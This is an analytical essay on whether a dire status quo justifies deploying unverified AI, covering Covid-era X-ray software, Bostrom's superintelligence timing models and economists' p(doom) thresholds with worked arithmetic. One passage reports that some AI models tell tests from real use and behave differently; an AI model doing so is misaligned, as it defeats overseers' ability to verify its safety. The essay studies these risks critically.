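# When a dire status quo justifies deploying an unverified AI system

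## What the argument says and what its terms mean

The argument from a dire status quo is a case for using an artificial intelligence (AI) system before anyone has shown that it is safe or that it works. Its claim is that if things are bad enough without the system, or are getting worse fast enough, using it can be a better bet than going without, even if it could well fail. People can make this argument about hospital software, self-driving cars, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

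In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for building superintelligence by comparing it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a slowly rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. The operation itself might kill the patient, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. Bostrom offers this analogy in place of one that compares building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Declining to play roulette is safe, but the patient who declines surgery dies of heart disease.

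A hospital in an epidemic faces a smaller version of the same choice. In the spring of 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the Royal Bolton Hospital in England began running software from the Mumbai firm Qure.ai on every chest X-ray it took, according to the BBC's *The groundbreaking way to search lungs for signs of Covid-19*. The software was trained on more than 2.5 million X-rays, only about 500 of them from confirmed Covid-19 cases, and it helped doctors decide whom to admit and whom to send home. A specialist at another hospital told the BBC that a radiologist's report can take hours or even days, which makes an instant answer appealing. He still wanted randomised trials first, to compare how patients fare with and without the software.

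### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The status quo is dire and no better remedy exists.
2. The system has a sufficient chance of helping.
3. Failure would not be so much worse than the status quo that it outweighs that chance.
4. Waiting to test the system would cost more than the test is worth.
5. The decision-maker is entitled to accept the risk for those who bear it.
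6. The decision-maker's judgement of the first four points is reliable.

If all six premises hold, deploying now is justified. Describing how bad things are supports only half of premise 1.

The heart patient easily satisfies premise 5, because the life at stake is the patient's own. A hospital chooses for everybody it X-rays, and whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone alive. Those people do not all want the same thing. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The patient can also hope for a doctor with no stake in the answer. In the epidemic, some of the evidence came from companies selling the tools. A spokeswoman for Behold.ai, which makes another X-ray tool, told the BBC that the tool had correctly sorted scans into normal and abnormal more than 90% of the time, on 147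 patients with suspected Covid-19. That figure may be accurate, but premise 6 holds only if a hospital under pressure can judge whether it is.

The argument also needs all six premises to be true at once. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 53% sure that all six are true (0.9^6). The premises are not really independent, since a poor judge will tend to get several of them wrong together, but even so, each premise can look strong when the full set is only slightly more likely than not to be true.

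### Expected value

Premises 2 and 3 involve weighing a chance of success against a chance of failure. The standard tool for this is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the heart patient will live one more year without surgery. Surgery offers a 70% chance of ten more years and a 30% chance of immediate death. Counting only years of life, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 years, against one year for refusing. Even with a 20% chance of success, surgery would be better, at two years against one. But if the patient's heart would last eight years untreated, the original operation would be a bad choice, even though its odds and its expected value of seven years are unchanged. A dire status quo strengthens the case for a gamble only by lowering the expected value the gamble has to beat.

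Expected value is an average, and people can reasonably want more than a good average. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails, even if a small bonus made the average outcome better than declining. Expected value also doesn't account for who bears the loss, so the argument needs premise 5 as well. With those caveats, Bostrom applies the same method to everyone now alive and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

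### What counts as a dire status quo

The status quo here means what would happen without the system, including what other remedies and other people would do in the meantime. It is a forecast, so relying on today's level of suffering can lead us to overestimate or underestimate how much people would suffer without the system.

Things may improve without the unverified system. In Bolton, a radiologist would still have read the scans without the software, only more slowly. The American College of Radiology advised against relying on chest scans to diagnose Covid-19 at all, so even a perfect reading had limits. Bostrom allows for such improvement in his argument about superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he thinks it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years for a safer launch. Narrower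 AI could supply that kind of medical progress, so comparing superintelligence with a world where medicine stands still biases the comparison in favor of superintelligence.

Keeping the status quo can also be dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models this danger with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. In the paper's simplest model, a world that freezes its technology keeps the same hazard rate forever, so disaster eventually happens. In the paper's illustration, history returns to 1924 over and over, with the same nuclear standoffs each time, until one of the replays ends in disaster.

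"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of nuclear war destroying humanity or its future is about 1 in 1,000 per century. If that were the only danger and the rate never changed, the average wait would be 100,000 years. Ord's estimate for all natural causes combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, is about 1 in 10,000 per century. The paper identifies technologies still to come, such as synthetic biology, as the larger threat. Anyone arguing that humanity's situation is desperate has to base the argument on those technologies, because the older dangers are too unlikely to support it.

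Bostrom considers the status quo dire for a different reason. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too. He deliberately counts only the interests of existing people. The same world looks far less dire if the measure is the survival of the species, because humanity has always continued as individuals died.

A status quo is dire if it leaves the people who would bear the risk with little to lose. It is merely harmful if it does real harm, perhaps enormous in total, but leaves most of those people with a great deal to lose. The total harm is a poor guide to whether a status quo is dire. Those 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or somewhat under 1% of the world's population, and they fall very unevenly. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death for a healthy person in their early twenties in a developed country at 0.05 to 0.08%. That person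 will die eventually but has decades to wait for better evidence, while the heart patient has months. Road deaths are a clearer case of a merely harmful status quo. Many people die, but nearly every journey ends safely, so a passenger who gets into an unproven self-driving car risks a life that was in little danger.

People also disagree about which danger is nearer. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, aged 58, weighs his chances of reaching 65 and worries that AI will kill him first. He calls the push to accelerate AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He and Bostrom both consider the lifespans of living people but reach opposite conclusions.

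Whether the status quo is a lasting condition or an acute emergency also matters for premise 4. Ageing and road deaths are lasting conditions, while epidemics and attacks are acute emergencies that rise quickly and then pass. In an acute emergency, a test result can arrive too late to help anyone, which is the best reason for skipping the test. In a lasting condition, a trial is worth more because its results will still be useful in ten years. The harm from delay does recur every year, but so would the harm from a bad system that nobody had checked. An exception granted because of ageing also has no natural end, since ageing will continue.

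Even in an acute emergency, acting quickly conflicts less with testing than it may seem. An epidemic, for example, soon brings a hospital the many patients a trial needs. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner told the BBC that getting evidence on the Covid-19 tools "wouldn't be too hard", but that nobody had yet presented any.

### State risk and transition risk

A driver whose car has broken down in the fast lane of a motorway at night faces two kinds of risk. The first is a state risk. Each minute in the car brings a small chance that another vehicle will hit it, so the risk accumulates for as long as the driver stays there. The second is a transition risk, also called a step risk. To reach the verge, the driver has to run across two lanes of traffic, which is dangerous for a few seconds. Waiting another ten minutes adds to the state risk but does not make the run more dangerous, and may make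 it safer if a gap opens in the traffic.

The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk: the chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. State risks therefore give a reason to hurry. For transition risks, whether to hurry or wait depends on whether waiting makes the step safer. Fitch, interviewing Ord about his book *The Precipice*, suggested that humanity should deal with state risks quickly and manage transition risks carefully.

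A dilemma arises when the same act would end the state risk and create the transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes superintelligence as such a case. Delay makes the launch less dangerous by giving researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, but the risk of nuclear war accumulates in the meantime.

Ordinary AI systems fit this picture badly. A faulty diagnostic tool misleads doctors for as long as they use it, rather than doing all its damage on the day the hospital switches it on. Switching it off prevents further damage, though it doesn't undo the harm to patients already hurt. Deploying such a tool therefore replaces one state risk with another. This is much less frightening than taking a risk all at once, provided that somebody is watching the results and is willing to switch the tool off.

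### What "unverified" means

A system is unverified when nobody has shown its safety or effectiveness to the standard that people normally require for its use. US rules for medical devices, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), give one such standard. A manufacturer may submit any kind of evidence, but the Food and Drug Administration relies only on valid scientific evidence to decide whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. No device is proven safe beyond doubt, and reasonable assurance falls well short of that. The regulator weighs probable benefit against probable injury, so a system can count as verified while some doubt about it remains.

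Wide use of an AI system does not verify it. Epic, a large American vendor of health records software, sells a "deterioration index" that predicts which hospital patients will become critically ill. KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020) reported that dozens of hospitals were using the index on Covid-19 patients while many were still struggling to check whether it worked on them. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reported that over 100 US hospitals were using the index and that it had not been independently evaluated.

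Verification for one purpose also does not carry over to another. The Bolton software already had a CE certificate, the European mark of conformity, as a tool to screen for tuberculosis and other abnormalities, according to MobiHealthNews' *Bolton NHS partners with Qure.ai for monitoring of COVID-19 patients*. Qure.ai then modified it for a new disease, COVID-19.

"Unverified" is often confused with "known to be dangerous" and "known to be imperfect". A system is known to be dangerous when evidence shows that it is, and known to be imperfect when someone has measured how often it makes mistakes. A scanner that misses one pneumonia in ten can be fully verified, and doctors can plan around the misses. If the scanner is unverified, they do not know whether it misses one in ten, one in two, or almost none. Neither enthusiasts nor sceptics can treat that missing evidence as support for what they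 already believed.

Bostrom's analogy to bypass surgery is slightly inexact here. Surgeons have performed that operation many times and can tell the patient the death rate, but nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. A closer match would be an operation that no surgeon has tried, with a success rate that the surgical team has had to guess.

Safety and effectiveness also don't always go together. *Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Ultrasound* describes small studies in which AI detected 83 to 98% of true cases of free fluid in the abdomen, a measure called sensitivity. Large trials of whether such tools change treatment or save lives are scarce. A tool can read an image correctly and still not help, for instance because doctors have no agreed treatment for what it finds. Oakden-Rayner raised this problem with severe Covid-19 in 2020.

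For premise 3, doubt about whether something is safe matters much more than doubt about whether it works. A useless but harmless remedy leaves the patient roughly where the status quo would have, minus the time and money, while an unsafe one leaves the patient worse off. The two doubts are harder to separate in diagnosis, where a false all-clear can send a sick person home. With superintelligence, people mainly worry that it would be extremely effective at something nobody wanted, rather than too weak to do anything.

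Verification may also be harder for AI than for drugs. Drugs don't behave differently because they are in a trial, but some AI models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the announcement of the International AI Safety Report (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). A good test result is then weaker evidence than it appears, which makes testing less valuable and also reduces how confident anyone should be in premise 2.

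### Degrees of deployment

To deploy a system is to put it to use where its outputs have real consequences. That covers a wide range:

- **A trial.** A limited number of people use the system, under observation, with a comparison group.
- **Restricted access.** Selected users get it, for selected purposes, and the supplier can withdraw it.
- **General release.** Anyone in the relevant group can use it, or has it used on them.
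- **Irreversible release.** Nobody can take it back. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

A good argument for one of these may be a terrible argument for another. Premise 4 treats using the system and testing it as alternatives, but a trial does both, so a desperate situation very often supports only a trial. However, calling a deployment a trial is not enough to make it one. The University of California San Diego's hospital told the BBC that it was trialling a pneumonia detector, but it was running the software on every chest X-ray it took, so it had no concurrent comparison group within the hospital.

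Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may have no single moment of launch and that systems may instead spread through the economy gradually. He models one launch date for simplicity and expects the reasoning to carry over to gradual deployment. It carries over less well if people can reverse each step, because they can then stop when something goes wrong, and they face a series of smaller gambles instead of one all-or-nothing gamble. If some step is irreversible, taking that step is still an all-or-nothing gamble. Ord told Fitch that humanity has done well by trial and error, looking at what went wrong after a disaster to see what needs fixing, but that a catastrophe which ends humanity's future leaves no one to do this.

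## How much risk a bad status quo can justify

A heart patient with a year to live can reasonably accept surgery at poor odds. How poor depends on the value of the status quo (S), of success (V) and of failure (F). Suppose the choice is a single yes or no, with no option of waiting, and the chance of success is p. Deploying then has an expected value of pV + (1 − p)F, which is higher than S when

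p > (S − F) / (V − F)

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. Its numerator is what the decision-maker loses if the gamble fails, and its denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes. For the heart patient, measured in years of life, S is 1, V is 10 and F is 0, so surgery is the better bet if its chance of success is above 10%.

Now put success at 100 and failure at 0. If the status quo is worth 30, deploying needs a 30% chance of success. If the status quo deteriorates to 10, a 10% chance is enough. But suppose failure would be a disaster as bad as success is good, at −100. The same deterioration then lowers the threshold only from 65% to 55%, and with a worse disaster it hardly matters at all:

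| Value of failure | Threshold if the status quo is worth 30 | Threshold if the status quo is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| −100 | 65% | 55% |
| −1,000 | 94% | 92% |

A worse status quo greatly lowers the bar for deploying an unverified AI system only if failure can't be much worse than the status quo. Someone who says "we have nothing to lose" is claiming that this is the case, and the claim needs its own evidence.

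Treatment can't leave a dying patient much worse off, although a botched one can still make the last months more painful. A hospital can limit the harm its X-ray software might do by having a radiologist recheck every scan the software passes as clear. A healthy passenger in an unproven self-driving car could end up much worse off than they are now.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom uses the same reasoning in his simplest model of superintelligence. The choice is between never launching it and launching it immediately, with a probability x that everyone dies at once. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live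 another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. In the terms used above, S is 40, V is 1,400 and F is 0, so a chance of success of just under 3% is enough.

The general version also allows for changes in how good life is. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

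m0 is the yearly hazard of death without superintelligence, and m1 is the hazard after a successful launch. q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. The formula works because someone with a constant yearly hazard m lives another 1/m years on average. In the main example, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to nearly 99%.

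The highest acceptable risk is much lower if superintelligence is less good at medicine. If success adds only 20 years to the 40 people have left, for instance because ageing proves too hard to stop, the limit falls to about 33%. Doubling the quality of life as well raises it to 67%.

The 97% figure depends mostly on the size of the benefit and only a little on how bad the status quo is. Someone with one year left could accept a risk of 99.9%, which is only slightly higher, and someone who expected another 700 years could still accept 50%. The status quo matters much more when the benefit is smaller. If success gave everyone 60 more years to live, a person with one year left could accept a 98% risk, but a person who already expected 55 years could accept only 8%.

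The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome, but a misaligned superintelligence that kept people alive in misery would be worse. If that outcome were as bad as success is good (F = −1,400), the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom adjusts in the other direction. He thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, plausibly even 100% on his assumptions, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Anyone who makes the optimistic adjustment should also make the pessimistic one, since both concern how a misaligned system would treat people it had no need to kill.

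### Risk aversion and the value of more

Economists usually use a curved utility function to model the reluctance to stake one's remaining years on a coin flip. Each extra unit of something good adds less utility than the one before. A common form is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the amount of the good thing and γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. At γ = 0 the function is a straight line, and as γ rises, large gains count for less and less.

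Bostrom sets γ at 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life. This is mild risk aversion, since a person with this γ would take a double-or-nothing bet on their remaining years if the chance of winning were above 60%. In his later models, where launch can also be delayed, he introduces this γ together with a 3% yearly discount on the future and a doubling in the quality of life.

Those settings can also be applied to the now-or-never choice. Discounting shrinks the 40 years to about 18 and the 1,400 years of doubly good life to about 65. That alone lowers the highest acceptable risk from nearly 99% to 72%. Adding the curvature, which represents mild risk aversion, lowers it only another 11 percentage points, to 61%. So most of the fall comes from caring less about distant centuries.

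Economists studying the same gamble have arrived at far lower numbers. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Both rates are illustrative. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, and the AI adds 10%, so society should keep it running.

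As people get richer, though, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. Once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss from extinction equals the gain from growth, and society should stop. With γ at 1 (log utility), that takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% against a gain of 10%, so society should not start at all.

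Jones then turns to a once-only gamble, much closer to Bostrom's. Adopting AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%, but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, pose a similar question to an imaginary planner who acts in humanity's interest ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes people out). In their example, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The highest acceptable risks of extinction are:

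| Risk aversion (γ) | Jones, faster growth only | Jones, faster growth and half the mortality | Growiec and Prettner, faster growth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | about 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most estimates of individual risk aversion support. At 0.7, the lowest value they try, their planner would accept any extinction risk below 100% in this example.

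### Why the models disagree

The value of 1 is a dividing line because at 1 or below, utility keeps growing without limit as people get richer, so enough wealth can outweigh almost any chance of extinction. Above 1, utility has a ceiling, however much people consume.

By Jones's numbers, people may already be close to that ceiling. If γ is 2 and a future of infinite consumption, starting at once, is worth 100, then by his formula the ordinary future without AI is worth about 93, and 10% growth raises that to about 98. Extinction is worth 0. The status quo isn't dire at all by this measure, and the planner would be risking a bounded but very large loss of 93 to gain 5. This fits the result from the threshold formula.

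Longer life raises the acceptable risk because its value isn't subject to the same ceiling. If AI also halves mortality, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the value of success rises to about 131 on the same scale, and the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A planner is then weighing longer lives against the risk of losing lives, so the declining value of money matters much less.

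Comparing Bostrom's 0.26 with a γ of 2 is also misleading, because his curvature applies to discounted, quality-adjusted years of life, while the economists' applies to consumption. Putting a γ of 2 into his formula would make immediate death infinitely bad and rule out every gamble. The economists avoid this by fixing the value of death at zero.

Growiec and Prettner's near-zero figures also depend on how well off they assume people already are. Working backwards from their table gives a current consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which life is worth no more than death, so people in the model have almost nothing left to gain. If their planner instead valued a year of life at six times yearly consumption, as Jones does, their formula would give an acceptable risk of about 8% at a γ of 2 and 16% at 1.5. Those risks are still low, but they are far higher than the one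 in 10,000 that their planner refuses.

People in the poorest countries are much further from the ceiling, so, as Jones points out, they would be more willing to gamble their lives for higher living standards.

How much risk is acceptable therefore depends mainly on whether superintelligence would bring long lives or mostly wealth. Someone who expects 1,400-year lives can accept enormous risks even with some risk aversion, while someone who expects very fast growth but ordinary lifespans should accept a few percent, or somewhat more. Forecasts of economic growth don't settle the question, because even infinite wealth would raise Jones's figure for acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

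### A chance that all die, or certain death for most

One objection to the go/no-go model starts from the paper's footnote 21, where Bostrom notes that the risk of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, a 97% chance that everybody dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the survivors. Hardly anyone would accept a plan to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Critics argue that if the model rates that plan the same as a launch with a 97% risk of doom, it is a poor guide to whether to launch.

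In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out the distribution of benefits and diminishing returns to life. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even when the expected numbers match. Random killing would also make the lives of survivors and victims very unequal, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

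The reply is right about what the arithmetic shows, but accepting it means accepting most of the objection. If a rise in average life expectancy doesn't make a plan acceptable, then the 97% limit can't justify a launch by itself. The limit doesn't settle, for example, whether a launch would need people's consent, as Häggström demands.

The comparison also counts against the gamble in one respect, because if 3% of people survive, they can have children and rebuild, whereas extinction is final. Jones concedes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, and that many people would instinctively set more cautious limits. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason why humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths. Reproduction can make up for individual deaths but not for the loss of everyone at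 once.

### Future people

Most people now alive would presumably like humanity to continue after them, and the go/no-go model gives that wish no weight.

Suppose the average person values humanity's survival as much as W extra years of their own life, and suppose humanity would survive without superintelligence. Extinction is then as bad for each person as losing W years on top of their own remaining life, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 1,360 / (1,400 + W). If W is 40, meaning people care about humanity's survival as much as their own, the limit is still 94%. If W is 1,000, it is 57%. If W is 100,000, which is modest for someone who gives equal weight to every future generation, it is 1.3%.

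Bostrom replies that it is useful to work out one moral view at a time, and that he doesn't endorse this one as the whole truth. He also thinks governments come closer to benefiting their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That seems correct, but one can care less about future people and still care a great deal about extinction. In the figures above, a mild concern for the future barely changes Bostrom's result, so the objection overturns it only if that concern is strong.

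Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their own families may roughly cancel out. A grandparent might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild might prefer an earlier one for the grandparent's. This argument covers only living relatives, so it doesn't address the wish for humanity to have a future.

Counting future generations can even raise the acceptable risk, as long as they too would live longer. Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born every year, forever, and AI would double their lifespans. A planner who counted everyone equally, whenever they lived, would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. But the example assumes that without AI, lifespans would never increase. If ordinary medicine would have doubled them within a century or two anyway, AI would add years only for the generations before then, while putting every later generation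 at risk.

### Other routes to a longer life

The same assumption weakens the case even for people now alive, because any other route to a longer life raises S. If medicine had a 10% chance of giving existing people 1,400-year lives without superintelligence, S would be 176 years rather than 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 87%. With a 30% chance it would fall to 68%, and with a 50% chance to 49%.

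Bostrom grants that such progress would favour waiting, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is, and his main results assume it won't happen. Critics find this strange because he tries so many different rates of progress in AI safety. He expects little help because medical advances need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world, and because nearly superhuman AI may make the world more dangerous before it makes people healthier. In the discussion he added that longevity research has so far progressed slowly.

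Those are decent reasons to doubt that help will arrive within a few years, but they are weaker over several decades, which is how long the average person has left in his model. Even a complete cure for ageing wouldn't remove every reason to launch. If people already lived 1,400 years and superintelligence would make life twice as good, the formula would still allow a risk of up to 50%. The argument would then depend on how much better life could become, and that status quo would be hard to call dire.

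A safer version of the same technology is also an alternative. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies how a regulator could pace development instead of allowing or forbidding it outright. In his main scenario, developing AI at full speed gives a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of it. A slower policy that puts spare computing power into safety research lowers that chance to 8% if the research is productive enough. A 75% risk would pass Bostrom's 97% test even if loss of control meant extinction, but that doesn't justify accepting it when the slower policy is available.

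## Deploying now or waiting to test

The threshold formula applies to a choice between deploying now and never deploying, but most decision-makers can also deploy later. A heart patient can wait for a better surgeon, and a developer can spend another five years on alignment research before launching a superintelligence. Waiting makes the surgery or launch safer, but it leaves people exposed to whatever made the status quo dire. According to premise 4, the harm from that exposure outweighs the benefit of the extra safety or knowledge.

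### When to stop waiting

Bostrom credits the simplest model of this choice to Binder (2021). The only goal in this model is humanity's long-term survival. Each year under the status quo, there is a chance δ (delta), called the hazard rate, that a disaster not caused by AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, wipes everyone out. Launching a superintelligence removes that danger for good if the system is aligned, and causes extinction if it isn't. The chance that the launch goes wrong is r, and safety research lowers r at a yearly rate of γ (which stood for risk aversion in the last section).

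Humanity comes through if it survives until launch day and the launch then succeeds. For a launch after t years, the chance of both is

e^(−δt) × (1 − r)

Waiting a little longer affects each part. The chance of surviving until launch shrinks at a rate of δ. The chance of a successful launch grows, because r falls by γr a year, and as a proportion of its current size that growth is γr / (1 − r). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

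γr / (1 − r) > δ

which is the same as

r > δ / (δ + γ)

So humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to δ / (δ + γ), then launch. If the risk is already lower than that, humanity should launch at once.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year. If δ, the yearly chance of extinction under the status quo, is 0.1%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 30 years. If δ is 1%, the best time is when the risk has fallen to about 9%, which takes eight years. A worse status quo justifies a riskier launch in this model, but even a 1% yearly chance of extinction, which is very high, doesn't justify launching at 20%.

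Even the lower of those hazard rates is pessimistic, since 0.1% a year comes to nearly 10% a century. If nuclear war were the only danger, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century were right, humanity should wait until the launch risk fell to about 1 in 10,000.

The model also implies that if δ never falls to zero, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system remains. A permanent hazard makes extinction certain in the long run, so any chance of escape is better than none. This follows from the model's assumptions, but one of them is that only superintelligence could ever bring δ down.

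### Whose survival counts

An actor that counts only its own survival will use a larger δ, because a government can be destroyed in a war that most of humanity survives, and a company can go bankrupt without anyone dying.

Suppose a government faces a 1% chance of destruction each year while humanity as a whole faces a 0.1% chance of extinction. With the figures above, the government launches after eight years, at a risk of 9%. Everyone else would be better off if it waited 30 years. Launching early cuts humanity's chance of long-term survival from 96% to 90%. The government is using its own hazard rate to decide something that affects everyone, even though its calculations are correct and its own situation may be desperate.

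Better safety techniques can help less than they appear to, because they can lead a government to launch sooner. If a new technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%, a government that will launch once the risk falls to 9% launches immediately. In the model, the earlier launch does no harm, because the government would otherwise have launched at 9% a few years later. It does harm if somebody would have used those years to stop the launch or to take over the project and run it more carefully.

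Bostrom's timing model has the same structure, with ordinary death in place of extinction. Since he counts only people now alive, the danger of waiting is that they die of disease or old age first. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is far higher than any plausible yearly chance of extinction. It follows from his assumptions that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

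(m0 − m1) / (m0 + γ)

where m0 and m1 are again the death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch. Since m1 is tiny, this is almost exactly Binder's formula with m0 in place of δ. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch point is about 19%, compared with 1% when the hazard is a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. Nearly all of that difference comes from whose death counts as the disaster.

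### Fast progress, slow progress

Bostrom calculates how long to wait for a wide range of starting risks and rates of safety progress. Some of his waiting times are below. The launch points come from the formula, with each yearly fall in risk converted to a continuous rate.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
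|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, ten years of waiting bring a 50% risk down to about 45%, while about 22% of the people alive today die. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it soon becomes so low that waiting longer would barely reduce it. Intermediate rates of progress usually favour the longest waits.

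These two kinds of early launch have very little in common, though. If progress is fast, people wait a year or two and then take a 1% risk of everyone dying, whereas slow progress leads them to take a 50% risk today. Someone who has given up on alignment research and someone who expects it to succeed within two years may both favour launching soon, but the pessimist would accept a far higher risk.

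Häggström objects that Bostrom's model sometimes favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk of doom. That happens when safety research makes no progress, so waiting achieves nothing. The 97% limit from the go/no-go model then applies again, and 95% is below it. When Bostrom discounts the future at 3% a year, still with no safety progress, the best choice is instead never to launch if the risk is 50% or more.

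When safety progress is slow, the results are generally sensitive to the model's assumptions. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by just 0.1% a year. With no discounting, the best plan is to launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, the best plan is to wait 142 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again, and adding mild risk aversion makes the best wait about two years. If the risk instead falls by 50% a year, the best wait stays between three and four years under each of these sets of assumptions. The model's recommendation is therefore fairly stable when safety research is going well. When research is going badly, which is when people are most likely to feel desperate, the recommendation depends mostly on how much they care about the distant future.

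Binder's model has different implications when progress is slow. If the risk falls by 1% a year and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%, the launch point is a risk of 9%, which takes 170 years to reach from 50%. Nobody alive today would benefit, but humanity would probably still exist.

Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds a pause for safety work to Jones's model of the trade-off between growth and extinction. It also lets the economy grow without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks because the status quo then improves by itself. Houlden later corrected the code and found settings in which some pause is best. Models like these help show what drives an answer, but a recommendation to launch immediately needs more support than a single model result.

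### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Until someone builds a superintelligence, researchers can only study weaker systems and hope their findings apply to it. Once they have one, they can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, then slower progress as researchers solve the easier problems.

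In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three and a half months, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. With the 5% rate, the first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half, to about 52% of its original level. The next five years only bring it down to 40%. This is why the best pause so often turns out to be 1.3 years. If such a system existed today, these would be the best pauses before launching it:

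- none, if the risk is 1%
- about three and a half months, if it is 5%
- 1.3 years, if it is 20% or 50%
- 6.3 years, if it is 80% or more.

A more dangerous world can shorten the best pause before launch, but it doesn't necessarily justify launching immediately. Bostrom considers a case where the death rate doubles once the system exists, perhaps because slightly weaker AI has helped people make new weapons. The best pause for a system with a 20% risk then falls from 1.3 years to between six and seven months, while for one with a 50% risk it stays at 1.3 years. At these levels of risk, the death rate would have to be much higher still for an immediate launch to be the better choice.

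If developers can also choose how quickly to build the system, then in the model, building it sooner is often better because the period of rapid learning starts sooner. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

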